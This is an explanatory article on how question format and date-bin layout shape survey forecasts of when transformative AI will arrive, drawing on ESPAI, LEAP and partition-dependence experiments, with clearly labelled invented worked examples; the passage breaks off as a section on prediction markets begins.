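# How question format and date bins shape forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive

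## What does a forecaster report when asked when transformative AI will arrive?

Transformative AI means artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Regulators, companies and safety researchers want to know when to expect it. They cannot measure the date, so they collect judgments. Survey organisations ask AI researchers, people with good forecasting records and the general public, while forecasting websites let anyone answer. Newspapers usually report the result as a single year.

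The year a forecaster reports depends partly on how the question is asked. Survey designers have to decide whether to give a year and ask for a probability or the reverse, where to divide the future into date ranges, how far ahead the scale should run and how to describe the milestone. "Transformative" is too vague to judge whether a forecast came true, so most designers replace it with a description of what machines can do. That can change what is being forecast. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, point out that some forecasts concern transformative AI and others concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across all intellectual work. These are different milestones, because an AI could transform the economy without being general.

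### One forecaster's belief about the date

A forecaster who is unsure of the date holds a spread of probabilities over many dates. Her *arrival distribution* is the full set of those probabilities, including the probability that the milestone never comes. Here is an invented example, as it might stand at the end of 2026:

| By the end of | Years ahead | Cumulative probability | Added since the row above |
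|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4 | 10% | 10% |
| 2036 | 10 | 30% | 20% |
| 2046 | 20 | 50% | 20% |
| 2076 | 50 | 80% | 30% |
| 2126 | 100 | 90% | 10% |
| Later, or never | – | – | 10% |

The *cumulative probability* is the probability that the milestone has arrived by a given date. It cannot be lower for a later date, since anything that has arrived by 2036 has also arrived by 2046. The entries in the last column add up to 100%.

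A *quantile* is the date at which the cumulative probability reaches a given level. This forecaster's 10% quantile is 2030, her 50% quantile, or *median*, is 2046, and her 90% quantile is 2126. In symbols, if T is the arrival date and F(t) = P(T ≤ t) is the cumulative probability, the quantile at level p is the earliest date t for which F(t) ≥ p.

Headlines usually give the median, which is easy to misread. This forecaster's median is 2046, which means she thinks transformative AI is just as likely to arrive by then as to arrive later or never. Her most likely years come earlier. She puts 20 percentage points of probability on the six years from 2031 to 2036 and spreads the next 20 over ten years. Her forecast has no average date if any of her last 10% belongs to "never".

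### The same belief in four formats

Suppose four survey designers each ask this forecaster in a different way. In the *fixed-years format*, the designer names years and she gives the probability of arrival by each. In the *fixed-probabilities format*, the designer names probabilities and, for each one, she gives the year by which she thinks arrival has that probability. The third designer offers *bins*, which are non-overlapping date ranges, and she divides 100% of probability among them. The fourth shows her a time axis on a screen, and she shapes a curve with a slider.

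| Format | The designer supplies | She answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed years | 2036, 2046, 2076 | 30%, 50%, 80% |
| Fixed probabilities | 10%, 50%, 90% | 2030, 2046, 2126 |
| Bins | 2027–2030, 2031–2036, 2037–2046, 2047–2076, 2077–2126, later or never | 10%, 20%, 20%, 30%, 10%, 10% |
| Curve with a slider | A time axis from 2027 to 2126 | A curve that peaks between 2031 and 2036, with half of her probability before the end of 2046 and 10% beyond the right-hand edge |

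All four answers come from the same function F. If the question fixes the years, the forecaster reports the value of F at each date, and if it fixes the probabilities, she reports the date at which F reaches each one. For a bin that runs from a to b, she reports F(b) − F(a). Adding up the bins from the left gives F again, so 10% + 20% + 20% gives 50% by 2046. The slider curve is the slope of F, so its height is the probability per year, and the area under it up to the end of 2046 is also 50%.

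Three answers do not determine a whole curve. Her fixed-years answers do not give her probability for 2030, and her fixed-probabilities answers do not give it for 2076. But the rows are consistent with each other, and with enough years, enough probabilities or narrow enough bins, the designers would all recover the same distribution. A forecaster who gives 15% to "never" cannot name a 90% year, because her cumulative probability stops at 85%, but she can still answer in the other formats.

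Few people answer the same question in several formats, so researchers compare groups. In a *split-sample experiment*, they randomly assign respondents different versions of a question. Large groups will hold nearly the same mix of beliefs, so if forecasters were consistent, the groups would give nearly the same dates. A systematic gap between the groups therefore comes from how the question was asked or, in real surveys, from how analysts processed the answers.

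Many respondents probably have nothing like the table in mind before they are asked, although the discussion so far has assumed that they do. Of the AI researchers who answered Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human AI. The others presumably worked out much of their answer on the spot, while looking at the years or probabilities the designer had chosen.

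### Who collects the forecasts

The *Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (ESPAI) surveys researchers who recently published at leading AI venues. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run it four times. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents for 2016, 738 for 2022, 2,778 for 2023 and 1,580 for 2024. In the survey's methods *FAQ*, Grace says her team writes individually to every author it can contact, obscures the topic in the invitation and offers payment. The team invited authors from two venues through 2022 and from six since 2023, including the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023, 15% of those contacted took part.

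Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press article, reports that the 2024 round sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, of which 1,580 remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake. The survey team thinks the sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at these venues. ESPAI therefore measures opinion among published AI researchers, who Grace and colleagues acknowledge are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

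ESPAI has two milestones for human-level performance:

- **High-level machine intelligence (HLMI)**: unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
- **Full automation of labor (FAOL)**: for every occupation, machines could be built that do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

For both HLMI and FAOL, AI Impacts tells respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, so a job counts as automatable even if employers keep hiring people for it. It also tells them to ignore work for which being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. In the 2024 round, the 50% dates were 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL, a gap of 56 years, even though the two definitions look similar.

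The survey includes a split-sample experiment. Half of the respondents get the timing questions in the fixed-years format, usually with dates 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and the other half get fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%. Each respondent sees only one format, to limit confusion. In both formats, each person gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues then fit a gamma distribution (a smooth, flexible curve with a long right tail) to each person's three pairs. They average the curves from both halves of the sample and find the year at which the average reaches 50%.

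Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging require judgment. The two halves supply different points on the curve, so part of any gap between them could come from the fitting, even if every respondent were perfectly consistent.

The *Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP) is a repeated survey that the Forecasting Research Institute began in the summer of 2025. Its experts are AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists. The institute also surveys superforecasters, who have unusually accurate forecasting records, and members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth wave, from April and May 2026.

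LEAP's milestone in that wave was AGI, defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. Human performance in 2025 is the standard, and running the system must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labor. Panelists forecast the system's arrival indirectly, by giving the probability that more than half of the LEAP panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and then the year in which they expect this agreement if it happens.

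The word "median" has a second use in these results. When the Forecasting Research Institute writes that the median expert gives an 80% probability, it has ranked the experts by their answers and taken the one in the middle. ESPAI's published year for HLMI is instead the median of a single distribution, made by averaging all the respondents' curves.

Metaculus is a forecasting website that is open to anyone with an account and scores its users' forecasts. For a question about a date, each user shapes a curve over a time axis with sliders, and the site combines these curves into a community forecast. Users choose which questions to answer, so the forecasters are not a drawn sample. Grace and colleagues cite a Metaculus median of 2039 as of 2023 and 2031 as of 2025.

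Smaller polls often report the share of respondents who chose each date range, and these shares are easy to mistake for probabilities assigned to date bins. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes a poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, in which 22.3% thought that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. A researcher in the last group may have been almost certain of that range, or may have thought it the best of several poor guesses. The three shares add up to 66% of respondents, but this does not mean that respondents saw a 66% probability of AGI within five years.

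### Two headline years and their questions

The latest ESPAI figure for HLMI is 2042, from results AI Impacts published in September 2026. LEAP's figure for AGI, from spring 2026, is 2050. The questions behind these figures are below, with the ESPAI wording from the 2023 round (AI Impacts says it has kept the questions almost identical from year to year).

| | ESPAI | LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| Headline year | 2042 | 2050 |
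| Who answered | Researchers published at six AI venues | The panel's experts |
| When they answered | December 2024 | April–May 2026 |
| Milestone | HLMI is feasible | Most LEAP panelists agree that AGI exists |
| Work covered | Every task | Primarily non-physical occupations |
| Cost of the machine | Below that of human workers | Up to five times that of human labor |
| Assumption | Science continues without major disruption | The milestone comes before 2100 |

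Someone who sees only the top row will take these for two estimates of the same event. The publication dates are also misleading, because the ESPAI results came out after LEAP's but the answers were collected more than a year earlier. Portfolio observes that the expected date determines how much time society, regulators and developers have to solve the safety problems. A planner who uses the forecast year without checking what the question asked may be preparing for a different milestone from the one the respondents had in mind.

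Even fairly careful accounts leave out details. The Forecasting Research Institute's post on LEAP's eighth wave gives the 90th-percentile definition in the main text, but a footnote to the same forecasts describes a system that exceeds top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Portfolio writes that ESPAI respondents had to estimate the year in which the probability of HLMI reaches 50%, which describes only the fixed-probabilities format. In the 2022 and 2023 rounds, half of the respondents never named a year, and the 2042 figure very probably mixes the two formats in the same way. In 2023, the researchers who answered with fixed years put the 50% date for HLMI twice as far into the future as those who answered with fixed probabilities.

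## How far do the dates move when the question fixes the years instead of the probabilities?

In the 2023 round of ESPAI, respondents given fixed years put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away, in 2057. Those given fixed probabilities put it 17 years away, in 2040. This 17-year gap is larger than the change between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, when the combined forecast moved 13 years closer. Grace and colleagues report that respondents given fixed years also gave later dates in 2016 and 2022.

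### How ESPAI assigns the formats

AI Impacts randomly assigns questions to each respondent, and most questions go to only 5–50% of the sample. This lets the team ask more questions without making the survey longer for each respondent. The random assignments are independent, except that each respondent sees the same question format throughout.

Chance is unlikely to explain the 2023 gap. The HLMI question had 1,714 respondents, roughly 850 in each format, and two random groups of that size would hardly ever differ by a factor of two, even with opinions this varied. Because respondents stayed in one format, someone who had already answered several timing questions with fixed years may have settled into a habit, such as starting low and adding 20 points each time. The measured gap includes the effect of any such habits, so it might be smaller in a survey with only one timing question.

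### The raw answers from 2023

The figures of 34 and 17 years come from fitted curves, but the raw answers show that the fitting is not the main cause of the gap. Respondents typed three numbers into text fields and never saw a curve, and Adamczewski lists the median of what they typed:

| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% probability | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% probability | 20 | 70 |
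| Years until a 90% probability | 50 | 100 |
| Probability within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Probability within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Probability within 40 years | 50% | – |
| Probability within 50 years | – | 10% |

The top three rows come from the fixed-probabilities group and the others from the fixed-years group. A consistent respondent names 20 years or fewer as her 50% date exactly when she thinks the probability within 20 years is at least 50%. At least half of the fixed-probabilities group named 20 years or fewer as their 50% date for HLMI. If the fixed-years group holds the same mix of beliefs, its median probability for HLMI within 20 years should also be at least 50%, but it was 30%.

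When the question fixed the years, the median probability didn't reach 50% until 40 years ahead, twice the 20 years given by the group asked about fixed probabilities. The true crossing point could be somewhat earlier, because the survey asked about no year between 20 and 40 and many people answer exactly 50%. This uncertainty doesn't affect the gap of 20 percentage points at 20 years, because both groups gave an answer that applies to that date.

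The gap also appears at 10 and 40 years. Linear interpolation between the fixed-probabilities medians gives probabilities of about 23% and 77%, while the fixed-years group answered 10% and 50%. Respondents who expect HLMI late show the gap too. In the fixed-probabilities group, 85% of people gave HLMI at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. If the fixed-years group were consistent with this, ranking its 20-year answers from highest to lowest would put an answer of about 10% or more at the 85% mark, but the answer there was only 4%.

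The fixed-probabilities group gave FAOL a 10% chance within 40 years, and the fixed-years group gave it 10% within 50. Among the 15% of respondents with the earliest dates, both formats put the 10% date 10 years ahead. The FAOL curve rises steeply after the 10% mark, so a small difference in years can mean a larger one in probability. A straight line between the fixed-probabilities medians gives about 23% at 50 years, more than twice the fixed-years group's 10%. The formats cannot be compared at 50% probability, because the fixed-probabilities group put that date 70 years ahead and the fixed-years questions stopped at 50 years.

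Adamczewski's example of a nearer milestone is the automation of retail sales work. In the fixed-probabilities group, 85% named 2043 or an earlier year as the 50% date. By the same reasoning as before, about 85% of the fixed-years group should have given at least 50% for 2043, but their median answer was 50%, so close to half of them gave less. For 2073, the fixed-years group's median was still only 90%, although at least 85% of the fixed-probabilities group had named a much earlier year as the 90% date.

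### The 2016 survey and its pilot

The team noticed the effect while testing questions for its first full survey, in 2016, on workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* reports that both these workers and the AI researchers consistently gave later dates when the question fixed the years. The workers were not AI specialists, which suggests that the gap does not come from something particular to how researchers think about their own field. AI Impacts gives no figures for the pilot and calls the evidence "modest". It says it has not seen the bias elsewhere, but *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier psychological research that documented differences between the two formats.

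Published accounts disagree about which years the 2016 survey offered. Grace and colleagues list 10, 25 and 50 years in the methods text of their 2017 paper. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues say in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) that the HLMI question offered 10, 20 and 40 years, and that they reused those years when they recontacted the 2016 respondents. The later account is probably right, because Zhang and Allan Dafoe co-wrote both papers, they needed the exact wording to repeat the question, and the 2023 round also offered 10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI. The discrepancy is too small to create the format gap, but it matters to anyone rereading the raw answers or testing whether the offered years influence respondents.

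The 2017 paper reports that question format affected answers to all its prediction questions. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) objected in *Forecasting Transformative AI* that no statistical analysis supported this claim. They seem to have missed a regression in the 2017 paper's supplement, which predicts the logarithm of each respondent's median number of years until HLMI from the format, the respondent's region and several other characteristics. The coefficient for fixed probabilities is −0.34 (standard error 0.17, p = 0.044). Since e^(−0.34) is about 0.71, fixed probabilities shortened the predicted time to HLMI by about 29%.

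This is fairly weak evidence by itself. The 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 1% to about 49%, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to a halving. The same regression shows a much larger difference by region. Respondents who had studied in North America as undergraduates gave timelines nearly three times as long as those who had studied in Asia.

### An objection from ten milestones

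One reader of the 2016 results doubted that the effect was systematic. The survey also asked about 32 narrower milestones, such as transcribing speech or composing a hit song. The reader picked ten for which both formats gave a probability at ten years. The fixed-years group gave a later forecast than the other group for five of them, the same forecast for three, and an earlier one for two.

This counts against the strongest reading of the 2017 paper, on which fixed years gave later dates for every milestone, but it is little evidence against a general tendency toward later dates. Excluding the three ties, fixed years gave later dates in five of seven cases. If the format made no difference and each case were a coin toss, five or more of the seven would come out later about 23% of the time (29 in 128). A real but moderate tendency would also often produce this result, so the count barely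 helps to distinguish the two possibilities.

Each of these milestones also had only 33 to 44 respondents in 2016, or around 20 per format. With so few people, most of them answering in round numbers, one or two respondents can change the result from a later forecast in one format to a tie. The 2023 HLMI comparison has about 40 times as many people per format, so it should carry far more weight.

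### Later surveys of AI researchers

The best independent check is a survey Zhang and colleagues ran in late 2019, with new respondents and a different milestone. They asked when machines would collectively be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. They randomly fixed either the years (10, 20 and 50 years ahead) or the probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%), and 289 researchers gave usable forecasts.

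Zhang and colleagues again used a regression to predict the logarithm of the time until a 50% probability. They found that fixed probabilities gave timelines 57% shorter than fixed years, so fixed years made the timelines about 2.3 times as long (1 ÷ 0.43 ≈ 2.3). The format was the only significant predictor in the regression that included both personal characteristics and features of the survey. Where respondents had studied was a significant predictor in a regression without the survey features, but not in this one.

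The estimates from the three surveys are 29% shorter in 2016, 57% shorter in 2019 and 50% shorter in 2023. The surveys differ in milestone, sample and method, so the increase after 2016 isn't evidence that the effect is growing. The 2016 interval also includes a reduction of nearly 50%.

It is not yet known whether the effect recurred in the December 2024 round of ESPAI, because the summaries published by AI Impacts and Portfolio give only dates for all respondents together. The gap has probably persisted, since the questions have hardly changed since 2023. Its size matters for interpreting the latest trend, because the combined HLMI date moved only five years between the two rounds, from 2047 to 2042, while the two question formats gave dates 17 years apart in 2023.

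### A survey in which the formats did not differ

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, used both formats for a different milestone. In May 2024, they asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when there would be an AI system with subjective experience, meaning one that perceives and feels things from its own point of view. In one version, respondents gave the probability that such a system already existed, that it would exist by 2034 and that it would exist by 2100. In the other, they gave the years by which the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

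| | AI researchers | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Year of 10% probability | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year of 50% probability | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year of 90% probability | 2100 | 2075 |
| Probability already, in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Probability by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Probability by 2100 | 70% | 60% |

Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and found no significant difference in median dates between the formats (p = 0.882). They had well over a thousand respondents, so an effect as large as the one in ESPAI would probably have shown up. Analysts therefore can't apply the same doubling to every AI forecast.

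The medians in the table differ, but the direction depends on the date. A straight line between the fixed-probabilities dates of 2030 and 2050 gives about 18% for 2034. The fixed-years answers were higher, at 25% and 30%, so in the near term the fixed-years respondents expected the milestone sooner. For 2100, the fixed-years researchers gave the lower probability, as usual, at 70% against 90% from the others. Because the two curves cross, a test that compares only median dates can miss the difference.

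Part of the gap at 2100 may come from the answer options. Respondents given fixed probabilities could not choose "never", and Dreksler and colleagues warn that this may have made their forecasts earlier and less reliable. Many respondents thought "never" was possible. When asked separately for the probability that no AI system would ever have subjective experience, the median researcher said 10% and the median member of the public said 25%.

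### Comparing surveys that used different formats

Many well-known surveys of AI dates used only one format, which in the older ones was usually fixed probabilities. For example, *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of about 170 people in 2012 and 2013. Respondents chose a year between 2012 and 5000, or ticked "never", for each of the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90%. Their median 50% date was 2040. The 2016 ESPAI, which averaged both formats, gave 2061.

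The format alone would push Müller and Bostrom's date earlier, and so would their definition. They asked about machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is a lower bar than ESPAI's. The 21-year gap is therefore not clear evidence that experts became more cautious between the surveys, and the published figures do not show how much of it each cause explains.

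The survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues has the same problem because it used fixed probabilities for all five of its transformative AI scenarios. The median respondent gave 25 years until a 50% chance that AI could do 90% of the tasks people are paid for. A fixed-years version would probably have given a later date, but nobody ran one, so the size of the difference is unknown.

Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing forecasts within a single format. When Zhang and colleagues recontacted people from the 2016 survey, they analysed 49 who had answered in the same format both times. This group's 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076. The change was not statistically significant, but a switch of format could not have caused it. In 2023, Grace and colleagues used only the fixed-probabilities respondents to test whether the HLMI date had moved since 2022, and found a clear change (p = 0.0001).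 They also point out that even the fixed-years date in 2023, at 34 years, was closer than the combined date of 37 years from 2022. The format therefore cannot explain away the shift towards earlier dates.

### Why fixed years might give later dates

Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so it is unclear which group the question format is pulling away from its real opinion, and it may be pulling both. Four explanations seem plausible. None of these surveys was designed to separate them, but the explanations imply different answers, and the existing answers fit some better than others.

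People's estimates tend to drift towards a number they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. Respondents who are shown fixed years, such as 10, 20 and 40 years ahead, may take them as a hint about the right timescale. If so, offering more distant years should produce later dates. The FAOL answers moved in the opposite direction. People who could name any year put the 50% date 70 years ahead, so offering 10, 20 and 50 years should have pulled the date closer and raised the probability given for the next 50 years, but the fixed-years group gave a lower probability. The HLMI answers do not fit well either, because the date people named freely, 20 years ahead, is the middle of the three years offered.

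The offered probabilities could also act as anchors. Asking for the year of 90% probability implies that there is one. A respondent whose probability never rises above 70% has to invent a date or refuse, and if she invents one, she will report more confidence than she has. This would make the fixed-probabilities dates too early, mostly at the 90% level and mostly among doubters, and a "never" box should reduce the gap. The explanation fits the answers about subjective experience in 2100 better than those about HLMI, where the groups already disagree at low probabilities. At least 85% of the fixed-years group gave HLMI a probability of 10% or more within 40 years, so nearly everyone had a real 10% date to report, and the formats still differed there. Some respondents also resisted the anchor. The mean answer for the 90% date of HLMI was about 457,000 years, so a few people must have typed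 enormous numbers, perhaps to say "never".

Rounding is a third possible explanation. Forecasters tend to answer in round numbers, such as 10, 20, 50 or 100 years and 0%, 10%, 50% or 100%. Rounding 2% down to 0% makes the milestone look later, and rounding 97% up to 100% makes it look earlier, so fixed-years answers should be too late at the near end and too early at the far end. The retail salesperson example contradicts the second half of this prediction, because more than a quarter of the fixed-years group gave 100% for 2073 and the group as a whole was still later than the other one. Rounding to the nearest ten also can't explain the 20-point gap for HLMI at 20 years, since it shifts an answer by at most 5 points. Rounding probably adds some noise, and it may explain why so many of the medians differ by exactly a factor of two.

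The last explanation is that people start from the present and adjust too little. With fixed probabilities, a respondent starts from today's date and moves forward until the milestone seems 50% likely, but stops too soon. With fixed years, she starts from today's probability, 0% because the milestone has not been reached, and raises it too little. The same habit would then make her dates too early when the question fixes probabilities and too late when it fixes years.

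A small amount of this could produce a doubling. Suppose the invented forecaster from the opening section, who believes in a 50% probability within 20 years and 80% within 50 years, always starts from zero and moves only four-fifths of the way to what she believes. When asked for her 50% date, she answers 16 years instead of 20. When asked for probabilities, she reports 50% only for a date at which she believes 62.5%, since 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%. Her belief rises by one percentage point a year between year 20 and year 50, so it reaches 62.5% after 32.5 years, about twice the 16 years she gave in the other format.

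For her 10% date, the same calculation gives 3.2 years against 4.75, a proportionally smaller gap. It resembles the gap between the FAOL medians of 40 and 50 years. The survey on subjective experience is harder to reconcile with the explanation. It asked the fixed-years group about the present first, which should have kept their later answers closer to the low starting point, yet this group gave the higher probabilities for 2034.

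Of the four explanations, only too little adjustment predicts errors in both formats and a gap of roughly the right size, but the evidence for it is indirect. A direct test would change the order of the questions. If respondents gave the 90% date before the 10% date, or the probability within 40 years before the probability within 10, they would no longer start from the present and the gap should shrink. The order would not affect rounding. To test for anchoring on the offered years, a designer could give one random group 5, 10 and 20 years and another 20, 40 and 80, then compare their answers for year 20. Zhang and colleagues came closest to this, offering 50 years to their new respondents and 40 to the recontacted ones, but the two groups also had different definitions of the milestone, so comparing their answers cannot isolate the effect of the years.

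## How do the number and width of date bins change the answer?

Bins also show a forecaster dates, and the designer chooses how many bins there are and where each begins and ends. A consistent forecaster who gives 30% to a bin covering 2027–2036 would also give 30% in total to two bins covering 2027–2031 and 2032–2036, so these choices would affect only how much detail her answer contains. But in experiments on weather, sport, share prices and inflation, groups who saw two bins usually gave them more probability in total than other groups gave the single, combined bin.

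The probability people assign to an outcome depends on how the possibilities are divided up, an effect psychologists call *partition dependence*. For AI dates, a survey with many near-term bins would produce earlier forecasts than one with many distant bins, even if both groups of respondents believed the same thing.

### The pull towards equal shares

A forecaster who has no reason to favour any of n possibilities might give each a probability of 1/n. This even split is called the *ignorance prior*, and its value depends on how she counts the possibilities. *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Fox and Rottenstreich, 2003) illustrates this with two questions about the same event. If someone asks how likely Sunday is to be hotter than any other day in the coming week, two possibilities come to mind (it will be or it won't), so the ignorance prior is 1/2. If someone asks how likely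 it is that the hottest day of the week will be Sunday, there are seven possibilities, so the prior is 1/7.

Most forecasters know something about the question, but *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) argues that they still start from an even split across the bins and adjust it too little, so their answers end up between that split and what they believe. A similar mistake may make fixed-years dates too late, though there forecasters start from the present.

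Partition dependence can't explain the gap between fixed years and fixed probabilities. A fixed-years question has two outcomes, arrival by the named year or not, so the ignorance prior is 50% for every year. A pull towards 50% would raise the low probabilities people give for near years and make their dates earlier, but in ESPAI the fixed-years group gave later dates. If partition dependence affected those answers at all, it probably made the gap smaller.

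### A model of the pull

Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, model a judged probability as a combination of two parts: the person's own support for the event, and a prior belief that all the bins are equally likely. A simple version of this mixture model is:

reported probability of a bin = λ/n + (1 − λ)p

Here n is the number of bins, p is the probability the forecaster would give the bin if the layout had no influence on her, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the pull toward equal probabilities. She reports what she believes when λ is 0, and ignores her beliefs and gives every bin the same probability when λ is 1.

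If k of the n bins end by date t, adding them up gives the reported cumulative probability:

reported F(t) = λk/n + (1 − λ)F(t)

Bin width doesn't appear in either formula, so every bin gets the same bonus of λ/n, whether it covers one year or thirty. Ten one-year bins therefore get ten times the bonus of one ten-year bin in the same layout, although both cover ten years. Width matters only because a designer can fit more bins before a given date by making the near-term ones narrower.

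### The same belief in two sets of bins

Suppose a forecaster's belief about the number of years until transformative AI is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. Her median is 10 years, and the standard deviation of the natural logarithm is 1. She therefore gives a 50% chance to arrival within 10 years, and about a two-thirds chance to arrival between 3.7 and 27 years from now. This example uses a λ of 0.4, chosen only for illustration.

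One designer offers her six linearly spaced bins, with cuts at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 years. The pull multiplies each of her own probabilities by 0.6 and then adds 0.4/6, or 6.7 percentage points. Her 50% for the first bin becomes 0.6 × 50% + 6.7% = 36.7%.

| Years ahead | Her own probability | What she reports | Reported, cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 50.0% | 36.7% | 36.7% |
| 10–20 | 25.6% | 22.0% | 58.7% |
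| 20–30 | 10.8% | 13.2% | 71.8% |
| 30–40 | 5.3% | 9.9% | 81.7% |
| 40–50 | 2.9% | 8.4% | 90.1% |
| More than 50, or never | 5.4% | 9.9% | 100% |

Another designer also offers six bins, but with logarithmic spacing, so that each cut is twice as far away as the one before.

| Years ahead | Her own probability | What she reports | Reported, cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1.25 | 1.9% | 7.8% | 7.8% |
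| 1.25–2.5 | 6.4% | 10.5% | 18.3% |
| 2.5–5 | 16.1% | 16.3% | 34.6% |
| 5–10 | 25.6% | 22.0% | 56.7% |
| 10–20 | 25.6% | 22.0% | 78.7% |
| More than 20, or never | 24.4% | 21.3% | 100% |

An analyst calculating the reported median has to assume how probability is spread within a bin. Suppose it is spread evenly. In the linear layout, 36.7% of the probability falls by year 10, and adding 13.3 of the next bin's 22.0 points puts the median at about 16 years. In the logarithmic layout, 34.6% falls by year 5, and adding 15.4 of the next bin's 22.0 points puts the median at about 8.5 years. The forecaster's actual median is 10 years in both cases, yet her two reported medians differ by a factor of nearly two. The two question formats differed by about as much for HLMI in 2023, but the gap here comes from an assumed λ, not from data.

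The reported chance of arrival within 10 years is 36.7% in the survey with linear bins and 56.7% in the survey with logarithmic bins. One of the six linear bins ends by year 10, and four of the six logarithmic bins do. The cumulative formula therefore gives a difference of 0.4 × (4/6 − 1/6) = 0.2, or 20 percentage points, regardless of what the forecaster believes.

The same 20-point difference can matter much more for someone who expects a later date. A colleague whose median is 40 years, with the same spread on the logarithmic scale, gives an 8.3% chance to arrival within 10 years. She would report 11.6% with the linear bins and 31.6% with the logarithmic ones. A reader of the second survey would think her probability was nearly four times what it is.

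The linear bins also move her reported median, to about 35 years, which is earlier than she believes, whereas they made the first forecaster's median later. Half of the linear bins end by year 30, so the layout shifts forecasts towards that date. The two forecasters' true medians are 30 years apart, but their reported medians are only 19 years apart. A panel can therefore appear to agree more than it does, just because everyone used the same bins.

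Changing the number of bins can also change the result. Splitting the first linear bin at year 5 makes seven bins, two of them within the first decade, and raises the first forecaster's reported chance of arrival within 10 years from 36.7% to 41.4%. Merging the four most distant of the original six bins instead, which leaves only 0–10, 10–20 and "more than 20, or never", raises it to 43.3%. Neither change moves the boundary at year 10. The pull toward equal probabilities applies to the last bin too, so it also affects the reported chance that the milestone comes very late or never.

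### Experiments that changed only the wording

The first evidence that people behave somewhat like this model came from questions that showed no bins. Fox and Rottenstreich worded questions so that some participants would think of two possibilities and others of many, as in the Sunday example. In one study, 73 participants read that a company would offer jobs to 10 of 100 applicants, along with part of a recommendation letter for one of them. The median estimate of this applicant's chance of getting an offer was 40% when the wording suggested two outcomes and 23% when it suggested a comparison with all the other applicants.

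The original studies were small. The four that *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) repeated had between 42 and 144 participants each. The replication had 603 American participants, who answered updated versions of all the questions. The table shows the ignorance prior each wording suggests and the mean answer.

| Event | Two possibilities: prior | Mean answer | Several possibilities: prior | Mean answer |
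|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day of the week | 50% | 31.9% | 14% | 26.7% |
| Michigan wins a seven-team lacrosse title | 50% | 27.7% | 14% | 25.1% |
| IBM has the day's biggest rise of 30 shares | 50% | 19.8% | 3% | 18.0% |
| The warmest day falls on a weekday | 50% | 56.8% | 71% | 66.9% |
| The applicant gets a job offer | 50% | 59.9% | 10% | 47.5% |

All five differences go in the predicted direction. The weekday question is the most informative, because the wording with more possibilities has the higher prior (five days out of seven) and also produced the higher answers. This rules out the idea that people give lower probabilities whenever a question makes them think of many alternatives. The evidence is clear for the two weather questions and the job offer, mixed for the lacrosse title, and absent for the IBM question.

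The effects were mostly weaker than in 2003, and one original result disappeared. Fox and Rottenstreich had asked participants to choose between $10 for certain and $50 if General Motors' shares rose the most. They found that 23% took the bet when the wording suggested two outcomes and 11% when it suggested many. Ding and Feldman used IBM instead and found 21% and 24%, a difference well within chance. But their participants received a flat fee and made a hypothetical choice, whereas some of the original participants were paid according to what they chose.

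These experiments may understate the effect of bins. A change of wording only suggests a way to divide up the possibilities, and participants can easily think of a different one. In the job question, among people who saw the wording with many applicants, 62% of answers were close to neither 10% nor 50%. Participants given a list of bins are less free to use their own division because they all have to fill in the same boxes.

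Letting people give a range instead of a single probability doesn't remove the effect. In *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, Smithson and Segale asked for a lower and an upper probability, and these ranges also shifted with the number of possibilities. Unsure participants could have given a range wide enough to cover the even split under any partition, but they didn't.

### Prediction markets

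The distortion might disappear in prediction markets, where people have money at stake and others can profit from their mistakes. Traders in these markets buy and sell claims that pay out if an event happens, so the price of a claim can be read as a probability. *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field* (Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues, 2013) looked for partition dependence in two experiments and two sets of existing market data.

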